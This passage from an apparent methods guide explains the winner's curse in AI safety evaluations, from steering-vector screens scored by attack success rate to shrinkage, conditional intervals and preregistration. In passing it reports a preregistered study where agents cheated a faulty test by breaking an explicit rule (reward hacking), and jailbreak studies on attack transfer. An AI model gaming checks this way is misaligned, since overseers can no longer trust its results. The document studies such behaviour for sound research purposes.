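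The team compares each variant with the highest score among the others and removes it only if it trails by more than a margin that allows for chance across all the comparisons at once. The team can estimate this margin with the paired bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test prompts, with replacement, and recalculates every variant's score on each sample. The more the differences between scores vary across samples, the wider the margin must be. Testing all variants on the same prompts makes the set of remaining variants smaller.

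*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied this method to data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found the same kind of uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks and ranked all 173 models on each sample. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Thirteen models ended up in the top group. The theory requires these smaller samples to handle near-ties, but they also add noise, so the leaders might keep first place somewhat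 more often on a full set of 500 new tasks.

For the steering screen, the margin is about 14 points if the variants' noise is independent. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the set of plausible winners would contain around 45 of the 60 variants. A shortlist of eight can still be reasonable, because the eight highest scorers include the best variant about 70% of the time in this example. The set is larger because its 95% guarantee has to hold even in the worst case, when all variants are nearly equal. Its size does show that the screen gives little support to a claim that one combination of layer and strength is better than the rest.

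When the leading variants are nearly equal, the team can choose among them on other grounds. For a steering vector, it might prefer the setting that causes the fewest needless refusals. If the team measures refusals on separate prompts and runs, this choice adds no further selection bias to the attack success rate, but the leading variants' screening scores remain inflated.

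## Estimating the winner's effect after selection

If a team knew how much luck had added to its winner's score, it could subtract that amount. In their work on the MUSE design, Xu and colleagues give an exact formula for the inflation with two treatments, but it depends on the true gap between them, which is unknown. With 3 seeds per variant in the running example, the higher of two scores is 2.0 points too high on average if the variants are equally good, but only 0.2 points too high if they truly differ by 10 points. Every correction therefore has to deal with not knowing the gap, for example by using new data, assuming how much variants usually differ, or reporting a wider interval.

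### Splitting the data

The simplest method is to choose the winner on one part of the data and report its score on the rest. The team has to split the prompts as well as the seeds. In the running example, the final 10 seeds are used to compute the reported score.

A team with only the 180 screening runs could choose a variant using two seeds and report its result on the third. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chosen variant's true effect would average 4.0 points instead of 4.6, because two seeds rank the variants less reliably than three. The reported result would have a standard error of 6 points.

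For two treatments, Berman and colleagues give the average loss from choosing wrongly as

average regret = Δ · Φ(−Δ / *s*)

where Δ is the true gap, *s* the standard error of the measured difference and Φ(*z*) the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Choosing on half the data multiplies *s* by √2. For two variants 3 points apart with 6 seeds each, the average loss rises from 0.6 to 0.8 points.

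Cross-fitting recovers some of the wasted data. The team chooses on half A and measures on half B, then chooses on B and measures on A, and averages the two results. But different variants may win in the two halves, in which case the average doesn't estimate the effect of either one. If all 60 variants are equally good, the same variant wins in both halves only one time in 60. Berman and colleagues also found that cross-fitting's confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples.

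### Shrinkage

Shrinkage keeps all the data and pulls each score toward the average of the whole batch:

corrected effect = *m* + (*x* − *m*) · τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here *x* is the variant's score, *m* the average score of all variants, τ the standard deviation of the true effects and SE the standard error of a score. In the running example, *m* is 0, τ² is 9 and SE² is 12, so the factor is 9/21, or 0.43. An observed drop of 8 points shrinks to 3.4, and the typical winning score of 10.6 shrinks to 4.6, the average true effect calculated earlier.

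The team can estimate τ from the screen. On average, the variance of the 60 scores equals the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the noise. If the scores have a variance of 21 and the noise variance estimated from the seeds is 12, the estimated variance of the true effects is 21 − 12 = 9.

This estimate is rough even with 60 variants. Chance alone could put the measured variance between about 14 and 29, and the factor between 0.15 and 0.59. A score of 8 would then shrink to between 1.2 and 4.7 points. With only eight randomly chosen variants, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the scores would vary less than would be expected from noise alone, and the estimated spread would then be zero.

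None of this works if the team discards the losers' results. Suppose it keeps only the scores of the eight shortlisted variants, which average 7.2 points. Because these scores all come from the top of the list, they lie close together, with a variance of about 4. Subtracting a noise variance of 12 gives a negative number, so the formula assigns all eight variants the same effect of 7.2 points, although their true effects average 3.1. Publishing the full list also lets readers do the calculation themselves. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, argues more generally that randomized experiments give unbiased estimates only if researchers report all the results.

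When every variant has the same number of seeds, shrinkage changes the scores but not their order. With unequal numbers of seeds, it can also change which variant wins. For example, a score of 8 points on 3 seeds shrinks to 3.4, while a score of 6 points on 12 seeds shrinks only to 4.5. Shrinking the scores before choosing a variant removes the advantage that noisy variants otherwise have in a ranking.

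Shrinkage also makes it reasonable to pool the stages. Over all 18 seeds, the final winner's average is about 6.6 points and the noise variance is 36/18 = 2, so the shrinkage factor is 9/11. The corrected effect is 5.4 points, the same as the average of the final test. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with a standard error of 1.9 for the final test alone. The extra precision comes from the assumption about the spread and is useful only if that assumption is about right.

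Reusing prompts can make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier version of the example, where a useless vector happens to suit some of the 100 prompts, chance differences in fit spread the variants' scores by 3 points on every seed. A team that measures noise only between seeds will mistake this spread for real differences and report 4.6 points for a vector that does nothing. The standard error in the formula has to include the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

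### Do Bayesian estimates need a further correction?

Shrinkage is a Bayesian method. The assumed distribution of true effects is the prior, and the corrected effect is the average true effect given the prior and the score. Statisticians disagree about whether this estimate needs another correction to account for the variant being selected as the winner.

In the usual Bayesian view, an estimate already shrunk toward the prior needs no further correction for selection. Across thousands of similar screens, some variants that score 10.6 points would win and others would come second, but if the prior is correct, the true effects average 4.6 points in both groups. Once the team knows a variant's score, learning that it was the highest adds no information about its true effect, so a second correction would subtract the same luck twice.

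However, this holds only on average over true effects drawn from the prior. For the particular set of variants a team tests, the estimate can be wrong in a predictable direction. If the vector is useless and the team assumes a spread of 3 points, the winner's corrected effect still averages 3.4. Xu and colleagues require an estimate to be right on average for whichever treatment wins, which rules out estimates of this kind.

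Estimating the spread from the data removes most of this error. When the vector is useless, the 60 scores vary about as much as expected from noise alone, so the estimated spread is close to zero and the winner's corrected effect averages only about half a point.

When one variant is far better than the rest, the formula makes the opposite error. It shrinks that variant's effect too much, because under the bell-curve prior such an outlier is more likely to be noise. Suppose one variant truly lowers the attack success rate by 15 points and the other 59 do nothing. The estimated variance of the true effects is then about 3.75, the shrinkage factor is 0.24, and the formula reduces a measured drop of 15 points to about 4.

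In *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*, Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014) tested five shrinkage estimators in 16 simulated trial designs with six treatments each. The shrinkage estimators usually had smaller errors than the plain pooled average, even in some cases where the prior was wrong. But one of the five, which had the smallest error in half the designs, did much worse than the others when only one treatment worked. In one such design, its estimates were too low by an average of 0.56 standard errors.

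A safeguard called limited translation keeps the corrected effect within one standard error of the raw score. In the example with one outstanding variant, the team would report at least 11.5 points instead of 4. The drawback is that it corrects less when the winner was merely lucky.

Some of their estimators also use a prior that depends on which treatment the trial selected, but the Bayesian argument against further correction requires a prior fixed before the data arrive. The argument is sound for a prior that the team could defend before the screen. A team with 60 recorded scores can at least check whether the scores look like one bell curve or a bell curve with an outlier, while a team with three variants must largely assume its prior is right.

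### Intervals that allow for the win

Conditional inference avoids a prior. It asks which true effects are compatible with the winner's score, given that this variant won. With independent, normally distributed noise, a winner's score must lie above the runner-up's score *R*, so the chance that it exceeds some higher value *x* is

Φ((*t* − *x*)/SE) / Φ((*t* − *R*)/SE)

where *t* is the true effect. The 95% interval contains every *t* for which this chance, at the observed score, lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. The value of *t* that makes it 50% serves as the point estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low.

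The table applies this to a winner that scored 8 points on 3 seeds. The ordinary interval would run from 1.2 to 14.8.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | −0.9 to 14.8 |
| 5 | 6.5 | −7.5 to 14.6 |
| 7 | 0.5 | −36.5 to 13.6 |

The correction hardly matters after a clear win, but after a close race the interval is almost useless. Any variant that beats a runner-up with 7 points must score above 7, and a terrible one will usually do so only narrowly. A score of 8 is therefore compatible with a very bad variant that was extremely lucky. The method does not account for how unlikely such a variant was to win. Close races are normal in a large screen, where the top two of 60 equally good variants are on average only about 1.3 points apart.

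Berman and colleagues describe a hybrid method by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that limits how wide the conditional interval can get. It first builds an interval wide enough to hold for all the variants at once, then keeps the conditional interval inside it. With 60 variants and a tenth of the 5% error allowance assigned to the outer interval, the limits are 13.6 points either side of the score, so the lower end for a score of 8 cannot fall below −5.6. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid intervals were more stable than those from resampling methods but wider than necessary.

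Both methods need the runner-up's score, which is another reason to keep the losers' results.

### Estimators that use both stages

The average of the fresh second-stage data alone is unbiased, but *The benefits of covariate adjustment for adaptive multi-arm designs* calls it inefficient. In 1989, Cohen and Sackrowitz found an unbiased estimator that uses data from both stages, and in 2008 Bowden and Glimm extended it to stages of different sizes.

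The method starts from the unbiased second-stage average. It then asks what that average would have been in expectation, given the pooled average of both stages and the fact that the treatment won. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* explains the theorem behind this step, named after Rao and Blackwell, which guarantees that the new estimate is still unbiased and is never noisier than the old one. For normally distributed scores with known noise, the result is

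estimate = *Z* − (*s*₂² / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)) · φ(*W*) / Φ(*W*)

*W* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) · (*Z* − *R*) / *s*₁²

where *Z* is the pooled average with each stage weighted by its precision, *R* the runner-up's first-stage score, *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard errors of the two stages, and φ the height of the standard normal curve.

Suppose the team takes only the best of its 60 variants forward, and that variant scored 8 points on 3 seeds in the screen and 2 points on 10 fresh seeds. The pooled average is 3.4. If the runner-up scored 2 points in the screen, the estimate corrected for selection is 2.9, because the win was clear and the screening score keeps much of its weight. If the runner-up scored 7 points, the estimate is 1.9, slightly below the fresh score. A variant with a true effect of 2 points that beat a score of 7 would have scored about 8.5 on average, so a score of 8 is slightly lower than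 expected and pulls the estimate below 2.

The unbiased estimate is only modestly more accurate than one from fresh data alone. In Bowden, Brannath and Glimm's simulation of six equally good treatments and two equally large stages, its typical error was 1.27 times the standard error of a pooled average without selection. Using the second stage alone would give 1.41. The biased pooled average did slightly better than either, at 1.23, and the five shrinkage estimators ranged from 0.65 to 0.92. Requiring zero bias for every possible set of true effects therefore increases the typical error.

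*Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* points out that the formula is also biased if the trial can stop after a disappointing first stage, and derives a replacement. Robertson and Glimm (2018), in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances*, extend the method to cases where researchers must estimate the noise variance and where they select several candidates.

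The running example selects twice before its final test. Bowden and Glimm (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, cover trials with this design, which they would call 60:8:1. Their unbiased estimate improves on one that uses only the final stage's data, but they could not show that it is the best possible one. Their formula is for trials that rank treatments on all the data so far. The hypothetical team ranks its shortlist on fresh seeds only, so it would have to adapt the formula.

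### Repeated splitting

A single split depends on which items happen to land in which half. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a protocol that repeats the split many times. It applies after an automatic tuner has searched for good prompts or programs:

1. The team freezes the shortlist that the tuner produced and takes a pool of test items that the tuner never used.
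2. It divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. It measures every candidate on the scoring half and converts the scores into weights. A candidate with score *s* gets a weight proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where the temperature *T* is 1 by default.
4. It measures the candidates on the held-out half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in all, and averages the results.
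6. It calculates how much each test item affected the final figure, both through the weights and through the held-out scores. It then reweights the items at random 2,000 times to obtain a confidence interval, without running the tuner again.

The weights replace picking a single winner because the pick can change between splits when candidates are nearly tied. In a controlled test, 95% intervals based on a single pick contained the correct value as little as 89.8% of the time near ties, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on the weights.

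Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They used eleven open models, four search budgets and two tuners: random search and DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts. The table compares SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the best candidate's score on the whole pool. Errors are in percentage points, and the verdict is whether tuning beat the default prompt.

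| Test and tuner | Error of best score | Error of SIREN | Correct verdicts, best score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Winner's curse accounts for only part of these errors. The reference value is what SIREN's own weighting rule gives over 100,000 random splits of the same data, so SIREN's estimate was almost certain to be close to it. The default temperature also makes the weights almost equal. Two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of 0.52 and 0.48, and SIREN would report about 35%, although a team that deploys the better prompt should expect nearly 40%.

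Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and the verdict was correct in 165 of 176 cases for both. Most of the apparent optimism in the table therefore came from the difference between deploying the best candidate and deploying a weighted mixture.

Unlike the other corrections, SIREN is meant to estimate the score someone should expect from the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying. This estimate is useful to a reader who plans to repeat a steering sweep on another model and will end up with a different layer and strength, but it is the wrong figure for a team that will deploy one particular vector. Even for the procedure, the formal guarantee takes the finished search and shortlist as fixed, so the interval leaves out how much a second search might differ from the first.

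### Which correction for which purpose

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections with the plain average, mostly in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They express the gap between the treatments as Cohen's *d*, the true difference divided by the standard deviation of a single observation. The table lists the methods they recommend for minimizing average bias and for choosing the best treatment.

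| Gap (*d*) | Predicting the winner's performance | Estimating the best treatment's value | Choosing a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Plain average |
| 0.8 | Plain average | Plain average | Plain average |

The bootstrap draws many random samples from the data, repeats the selection in each, and subtracts the average overestimate from the winner's estimated effect. Its standard form is unreliable when the treatments are nearly tied. Corrected versions need a tuning parameter, and a poorly chosen value can turn the overestimate into an underestimate.

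For confidence intervals, Berman and colleagues recommend sample splitting when the leaders are tied, ordinary intervals when the gap between them is large, and either the hybrid method or their own method in between. Their method builds the interval from the data without assuming a bell curve and uses a different cut-off when the leaders are nearly tied. Attack success rates are based on yes-or-no outcomes, and for these their method performed best in small samples, where sample splitting and the hybrid method gave intervals that were too narrow.

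A safety team can't apply the row for large gaps directly. In the running example, a *d* of 0.8 is a gap of 4.8 points, which is about one standard error of the difference between two variants with 3 seeds each. In the simulations, which had 10 to 50 participants per treatment, the same *d* was 1.8 to 4 standard errors. The gap in the screen would have to be roughly 9 to 20 points to be that many standard errors.

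The number of candidates also affects how the methods compare. Berman and colleagues ran another simulation based on real website experiments, with 2 to 10 treatments, most of which had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias with few treatments, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. That favours shrinkage for a screen of 60, though nobody in this comparison tested that many.

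### When a model fills in the missing results

All these corrections assume that each measurement is right on average before selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption fails. It studies policies that assign each person an option, such as a city for a refugee to settle in. Nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers often train a model to predict it, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and report the predicted gain. Of 55 papers on such policies in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies this way.

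Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, where no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 more. The method from a well-known study of refugee matching estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

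Splitting the data does not solve this if the models fitted to both halves make the same mistakes. In one of their examples, an outcome improves steadily with the dose of a treatment and then falls to zero at the maximum dose. If the fall begins at 90% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to the data predicts 95% of the peak outcome at the maximum dose instead of zero. With unlimited data, any other random sample gives the same line, which seems to confirm the wrong prediction. A steering team could make this mistake by fitting a line to its results and reporting the predicted effect at the strongest setting without testing that setting.

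Bastani and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't show that the real refugee programmes fail. One of the original research teams has since estimated the gains without relying on a model's predictions. The same problem arises when a team uses a predictor to choose a different vector for each prompt and then evaluates the policy with a similar predictor. The safe alternative is to run the chosen policy on new prompts and measure the answers. An ordinary sweep, in which the team runs every variant on randomly drawn prompts and averages the results, doesn't have this problem.

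### Matching the method to the pipeline

For a steering vector or a prompt filter, the best method is to fix the winner and report its average on fresh seeds and prompts. For the hypothetical team, this is the average over the last 10 seeds. If a standard error of 1.9 points is too large, running more seeds is better than adjusting the estimate with a formula.

For a fine-tuning recipe, each new seed may require training a large model again, so the two-stage estimators are worth the extra effort. They require the team to have fixed a selection rule in advance and followed it. If the team has recorded many comparable variants, shrinkage will probably give a smaller error. Reporting the shrinkage estimate next to the fresh average shows how much it depends on the prior.

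A team with no budget for fresh runs should shrink its winner's score using the scores of all the screened variants, with a cap on how far any score can move (limited translation) in case one variant is exceptional. With only two or three variants, there is too little data to estimate the spread of true effects, so a conditional or hybrid interval better reflects the uncertainty, even if it is too wide to support a claim.

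Repeated splitting suits a paper that recommends a search procedure to others. The team should set the temperature low enough that the weights resemble the choice people will make.

When an AI agent has run the search, later variants depend on earlier scores, and the agent may have submitted the same method many times. The variants are then no longer a batch drawn from one distribution, and no fixed rule describes how the winner was selected. Shrinkage and the conditional formulas are therefore no longer justified, and the team needs to test the winner on data whose scores the agent has never seen.

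## Preregistration and seed budgets for safety experiments

Most corrections for selection need facts that papers often leave out, such as how many variants the team tried, what the losers scored and what rule it used to pick the winner. A team that preregisters its study has to settle these matters in advance, because it writes down its hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting any data and deposits the document somewhere that time-stamps it. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the result, which removes publication bias for that study.

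In the textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens writes that the main purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severely researchers tested a prediction, meaning how likely the test was to show that the prediction was wrong if it was. Lakens adds that preregistering a study does not in itself make it better or worse.

A registered screen is just as noisy as an unregistered one. If the steering vector in the running example does nothing, the best of its 60 variants still appears to lower the attack success rate by 8 points. But with registration, the reader can see how many variants the team tried and interpret that figure accordingly. A useless variant chosen in advance would have only a 1% chance of showing a drop of 8 points or more on 3 seeds, while the chance that at least one of 60 would do so is 47%.

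Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin, cited by Lakens, compared trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease published before and after researchers had to register their main outcome. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

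### A registration for the running example

The hypothetical team could register its search as follows.

1. **Variants.** The team lists all 60 combinations of layer and strength, the file of training pairs behind the vector and the exact version of the model. It adds no variants later.
2. **Earlier work.** It states how many other vectors and settings it has already tried, and on which prompts.
3. **Screen.** Each variant gets 3 runs, with seeds 1 to 3. Every run uses 100 harmful prompts drawn at random from pool A. The eight variants with the largest average drop in attack success rate go on.
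4. **Shortlist.** These eight get 5 runs each, with seeds 4 to 8 and prompts from pool B. The variant with the largest average drop on these 5 runs alone wins.
5. **Final test.** The winner gets 10 runs, with seeds 9 to 18 and prompts from pool C. The three pools have no prompts in common.
6. **Scoring.** A named judge model with fixed instructions labels every answer. Incomprehensible answers stay in the total and count as not complying, and the team reports their share. If a run crashes, the team repeats it once with the same seed.
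7. **Baseline.** The unsteered model also gets 10 runs on pool C, in the same job queue. If its average is more than 3.7 points from the known baseline, the team looks for the cause before opening the winner's results.
8. **Pass rule.** The winner passes if its average drop in the final test is at least 3.1 points. If it fails, no other variant takes its place.
9. **Final estimate.** The team reports the average drop over seeds 9 to 18 with its 95% interval, whether or not the winner passes.
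10. **Publication.** It publishes the scores of all 60 variants and all eight shortlisted ones, together with a dated list of every change to the plan.

The scoring rule can decide the result. Suppose a strong vector produces 20 harmful answers, 20 garbled ones and 60 refusals. The attack success rate is 20% if the team counts the garbled answers in the total and 25% if it drops them. This 5-point difference is larger than the drop required to pass. Both rules are defensible, so a team that chooses after seeing the scores can nearly always justify whichever gives the better result.

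The baseline runs check the evaluation setup. A new version of the judge or an unusually easy pool of prompts would shift the steered and unsteered scores together, and without the baseline runs the team would attribute that shift to the vector. The limit of 3.7 points is 1.96 standard errors, so noise alone would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

Lakens recommends registering the analysis as computer code and testing it on simulated data first, since verbal descriptions leave too many choices open. Here the team would simulate 230 scores, run its script on them and check that the script picks eight variants, then one, and prints the right average. By repeating this thousands of times with a vector that has no effect, the team can also confirm that the vector passes in about 5% of runs.

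### What a frozen rule is worth

Nguyen's work on coding agents, in which all three candidates failed their confirmations, includes a simulation of the pass rule. Nguyen fixed the rule's five conditions before any outcomes existed. The first two were the minimum gain of 3.45 points and the p-value limit of 0.025 used in those confirmations. The third was that at least three repositories had to improve, and the gain had to stay positive whichever single repository was left out. The fourth was that the agent could take at most 1.2 times as long as before, without more technical errors. The fifth was that no repository could lose the equivalent of two solved tasks.

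Nguyen simulated this rule on a small panel of 72 tasks and a large one of 200.

| Simulated situation | Passes, small panel | Passes, large panel |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, tasks exchangeable | 0.23–1.90% | 0.00–0.50% |
| Serious harm in a fifth of repositories, offset by gains elsewhere | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Useless candidate, with its worst tasks removed once the results are known | 31.8% | 40.8% |
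| Real gain of about 5 points, spread evenly | about 60% | about 90% |
| Real gain, but in only four repositories | 15.9% | 24.9% |

"Exchangeable" means roughly that the candidate is as likely to do better as worse on any task. Under that condition, a useless candidate almost never passes. If the researcher may drop the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, such a candidate passes about a third of the time or more, even though the written conditions are the same. The larger panel is somewhat more vulnerable to this.

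Suppose the steering vector does nothing and the team discards the two worst of its 10 final runs, perhaps because they "looked broken". The average of the other eight is 1.9 points too high, and the chance of passing the 3.1-point threshold rises from 5% to about 27%. Discarding two runs is easy to excuse afterwards, so the team has to define a broken run in the registration.

A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. A candidate that helps in most repositories but badly harms a few, with no benefit on average, passes about 8% of the time, more than three times the nominal 2.5%. The rule also misses most improvements that are limited to four repositories. A safety team whose defence works against only one or two families of attack would have the same difficulty, and should simulate that case before choosing a rule.

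### Dividing a fixed budget

The hypothetical team spends 180 runs on the screen, 40 on the shortlist and 10 on the final test. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the team could do considerably better with the same 230 runs.

| Runs per variant in the screen | Shortlist | Runs in the final test | Winner's average true effect | Standard error of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
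| 3 | 8 variants, 5 runs each | 10 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | none | 50 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 variants, 10 runs each | 30 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 8 variants, 10 runs each | 90 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

Removing one seed per variant from the screen frees 60 runs, which give the team a slightly better vector and a much more precise figure when used later. Even a screen with one seed per variant produces a winner of nearly the same quality as the original plan, with a third of the error. The original screen uses most of its runs on variants that never come close to winning. The shortlist is still worth keeping because it improves the choice with only 80 runs, 10 for each of eight variants.

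The figures depend on the assumed spread between variants, but little of the advice does. If variants differ enormously, one seed is enough to find a good one. If they hardly differ, it matters little which one wins, and the runs are better used to measure the winner. A large screen is useful mainly when the spread is moderate, as it is in the table.

It makes sense to plan the final test first and give the screen what is left. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of passing, the team needs

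runs = ((1.645 + 1.282) · σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the smallest effect worth detecting. With 6 points of noise and an effect of 3 points, that is 35 runs. The original 10 runs would fail a vector truly worth 3 points slightly more than half the time.

Fresh test items also run out. By the end of the project, experiments had used 479 of Nguyen's 579 validated tasks. The other 100 came from six repositories, but 68 were from one repository and three others had only one task each. They could not support another confirmation under a rule that requires improvement in several repositories. Safety teams should expect to run out of fresh harmful prompts too. For instance, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from one public benchmark, but these combine only 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. A team that screens on all 300 requests has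 no fresh ones left in that set, however many templates it adds.

### Registration in practice

Researchers have begun to preregister experiments on language models, and have sometimes had to give up a conclusion as a result. In the October 2026 jailbreak study, Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret each result, before every experiment. They had found that the jailbreaks that work on a model depend heavily on its pretraining run, and wanted to test whether this held when the safety training data changed. They predicted that two models with the same base model but different safety data would resemble each other more than two models with the same safety data but separate pretraining runs. The prediction failed, because the models with the same base had a correlation of 0.558, while those from separate pretraining runs averaged 0.811.

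The plan had already divided the possible results into three bands. A result at or below the lowest threshold, which came out at 0.788, would limit the claim about pretraining runs to models with the same safety training. The result fell in that band, so Chang and colleagues limited the claim. They also report a more favorable comparison, in which models from the same run still correlated better across the two sets of safety data than models from different runs did (0.558 against 0.470), but they say they chose it after seeing the data. They say the same of their grouping of template leads by size, so the reversal rates for leads of 10 to 20 points are exploratory.

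*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Vaid wrote a protocol for each experiment with the design, sample size, main outcome, planned comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each result, and committed it to the project's code repository before the experiment began. Vaid chose the sample sizes using simulations based on earlier experiments, and most conditions had 84 agents.

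The experiments built on one another. A note from an honest agent in the team's shared record did not reduce cheating in the fifth experiment, but a warning in the team's chat did in the sixth, and the eighth compared the two directly. Vaid planned the pooled analysis of all the experiments only after running them, and treats the registered tests within each experiment as the confirmatory evidence. The protocols will become public with the published article. Until then, Vaid's own statement is the only evidence for the time stamps.

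In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, method descriptions were frozen so that an agent couldn't rewrite its idea to suit the result. Freezing doesn't limit how many ideas are tried, so the best result among 1,601 frozen methods can still be due to luck. The system's record of every attempt is more useful for assessing the winner's curse, because readers can see how many methods the best one was chosen from.

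Nguyen's registered comparison of four prompt formats is a good example of how to handle a plan that goes wrong. The run of 4,620 jobs stopped three times, once because the system ran out of memory. The researchers then started only jobs that had not yet run and repeated the 24 interrupted ones once. They logged each problem while the outcomes were still hidden, so they could not have chosen these repairs for their effect on the result. They had also registered extra analyses that scored the interrupted jobs as failures, and these led to the same conclusion.

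### Two proposals

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that preregistration should become standard for behavioural experiments on AI agents. These experiments are both cheap and flexible, so a researcher can try many versions without mentioning them in the paper. Researchers who study people can also analyse their data in many ways, but every new participant costs money. Standard machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and scores are fixed.

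Vaccaro illustrated the danger by testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant first number pull a later estimate toward it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects well above the usual human range, so a researcher could have picked a few versions and reported almost any conclusion. This range shows that one chosen version is a poor guide to the rest, but it doesn't measure how much flexibility alone can distort a result, because some of the variation must come from real differences between models and questions.

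Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, sampling settings, full prompts, limits on retries, the judge and the treatment of refusals. Researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study. They may register in stages, with rules such as adding more context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%. The proposal concerns studies of behaviour, but steering sweeps are also easy to run many times with different settings, so most of the template would apply unchanged.

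In an older proposal, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher suggests countering publication bias with a registry of planned safety experiments and a journal that guarantees to publish their results, including failures. Researchers would waste less time repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day use the full record to forecast how AI systems behave.

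Scher then argues against it. A failed experiment is informative only if someone competent ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, whose time may be better spent elsewhere. Some work is private. Listing dangerous research would draw attention to it, while omitting it would leave a conspicuous gap. Writing up failures also takes effort and brings little prestige. Scher concludes that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea" and suggests smaller steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

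That verdict seems reasonable for a central registry with its own journal, but addressing the winner's curse within one study requires much less. The hypothetical team can publish a table of 60 scores with its paper, without a registry or a reviewer.

### Objections

A team can register its final test even if the screen was too exploratory to plan, because once it has a winner, it knows exactly what it wants to measure and can register those 10 runs alone. Vaid's experiments show that registered tests can build on exploratory findings. Some researchers object that exploratory work cannot be specified in advance, and Lakens largely agrees, advising researchers who find themselves making arbitrary choices in a registration to consider that they may not be ready to test a prediction. This objection applies almost entirely to the screen, where a team still learning how steering behaves will change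 its vectors, prompts and measures every day. If the screen changes too often to register, a log of everything tried is enough.

Others worry that registration is easy to evade when runs are cheap. Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, who see little benefit in registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". A team could run the whole study, see that it works, and only then register it. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary, and that a team that must disclose its pilots takes a greater risk if it lies.

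The second part of that reply is weak against a dishonest team, but using fresh data for the registered test removes much of the worry. Private pilots on other seeds and prompts help the team choose a better variant without biasing the final estimate. The harm comes from running the final test several times and registering the attempt that passed. With five hidden attempts, a useless vector would pass at least once 23% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single attempt. To prevent this, an outside group could hold the final prompts, or a public lottery after registration could decide which prompts and seeds the team must use. Either would be better protection than a signed statement that data collection has not begun.

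Publishing code is not enough, even though it lets anyone rerun an AI experiment, because the code reproduces only the path that the team reported. If it also fixes the seeds, a rerun may reproduce the winner's lucky score almost exactly, which can be mistaken for confirmation. Published code is valuable here mainly because it makes it easier to test the result with new seeds and prompts.

Registered studies can also fail to replicate. Suppose one in ten vectors that reach the final test lowers the attack success rate by 4 points, and the rest do nothing. With 10 runs, the effective vectors pass 68% of the time and the useless ones 5%, so about 40% of all passes are false, even if every study follows its registration exactly. A result may also be correct for one base model and fail on the next. Vague plans are another problem, because a registration that doesn't say how to treat garbled answers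 leaves that choice open.

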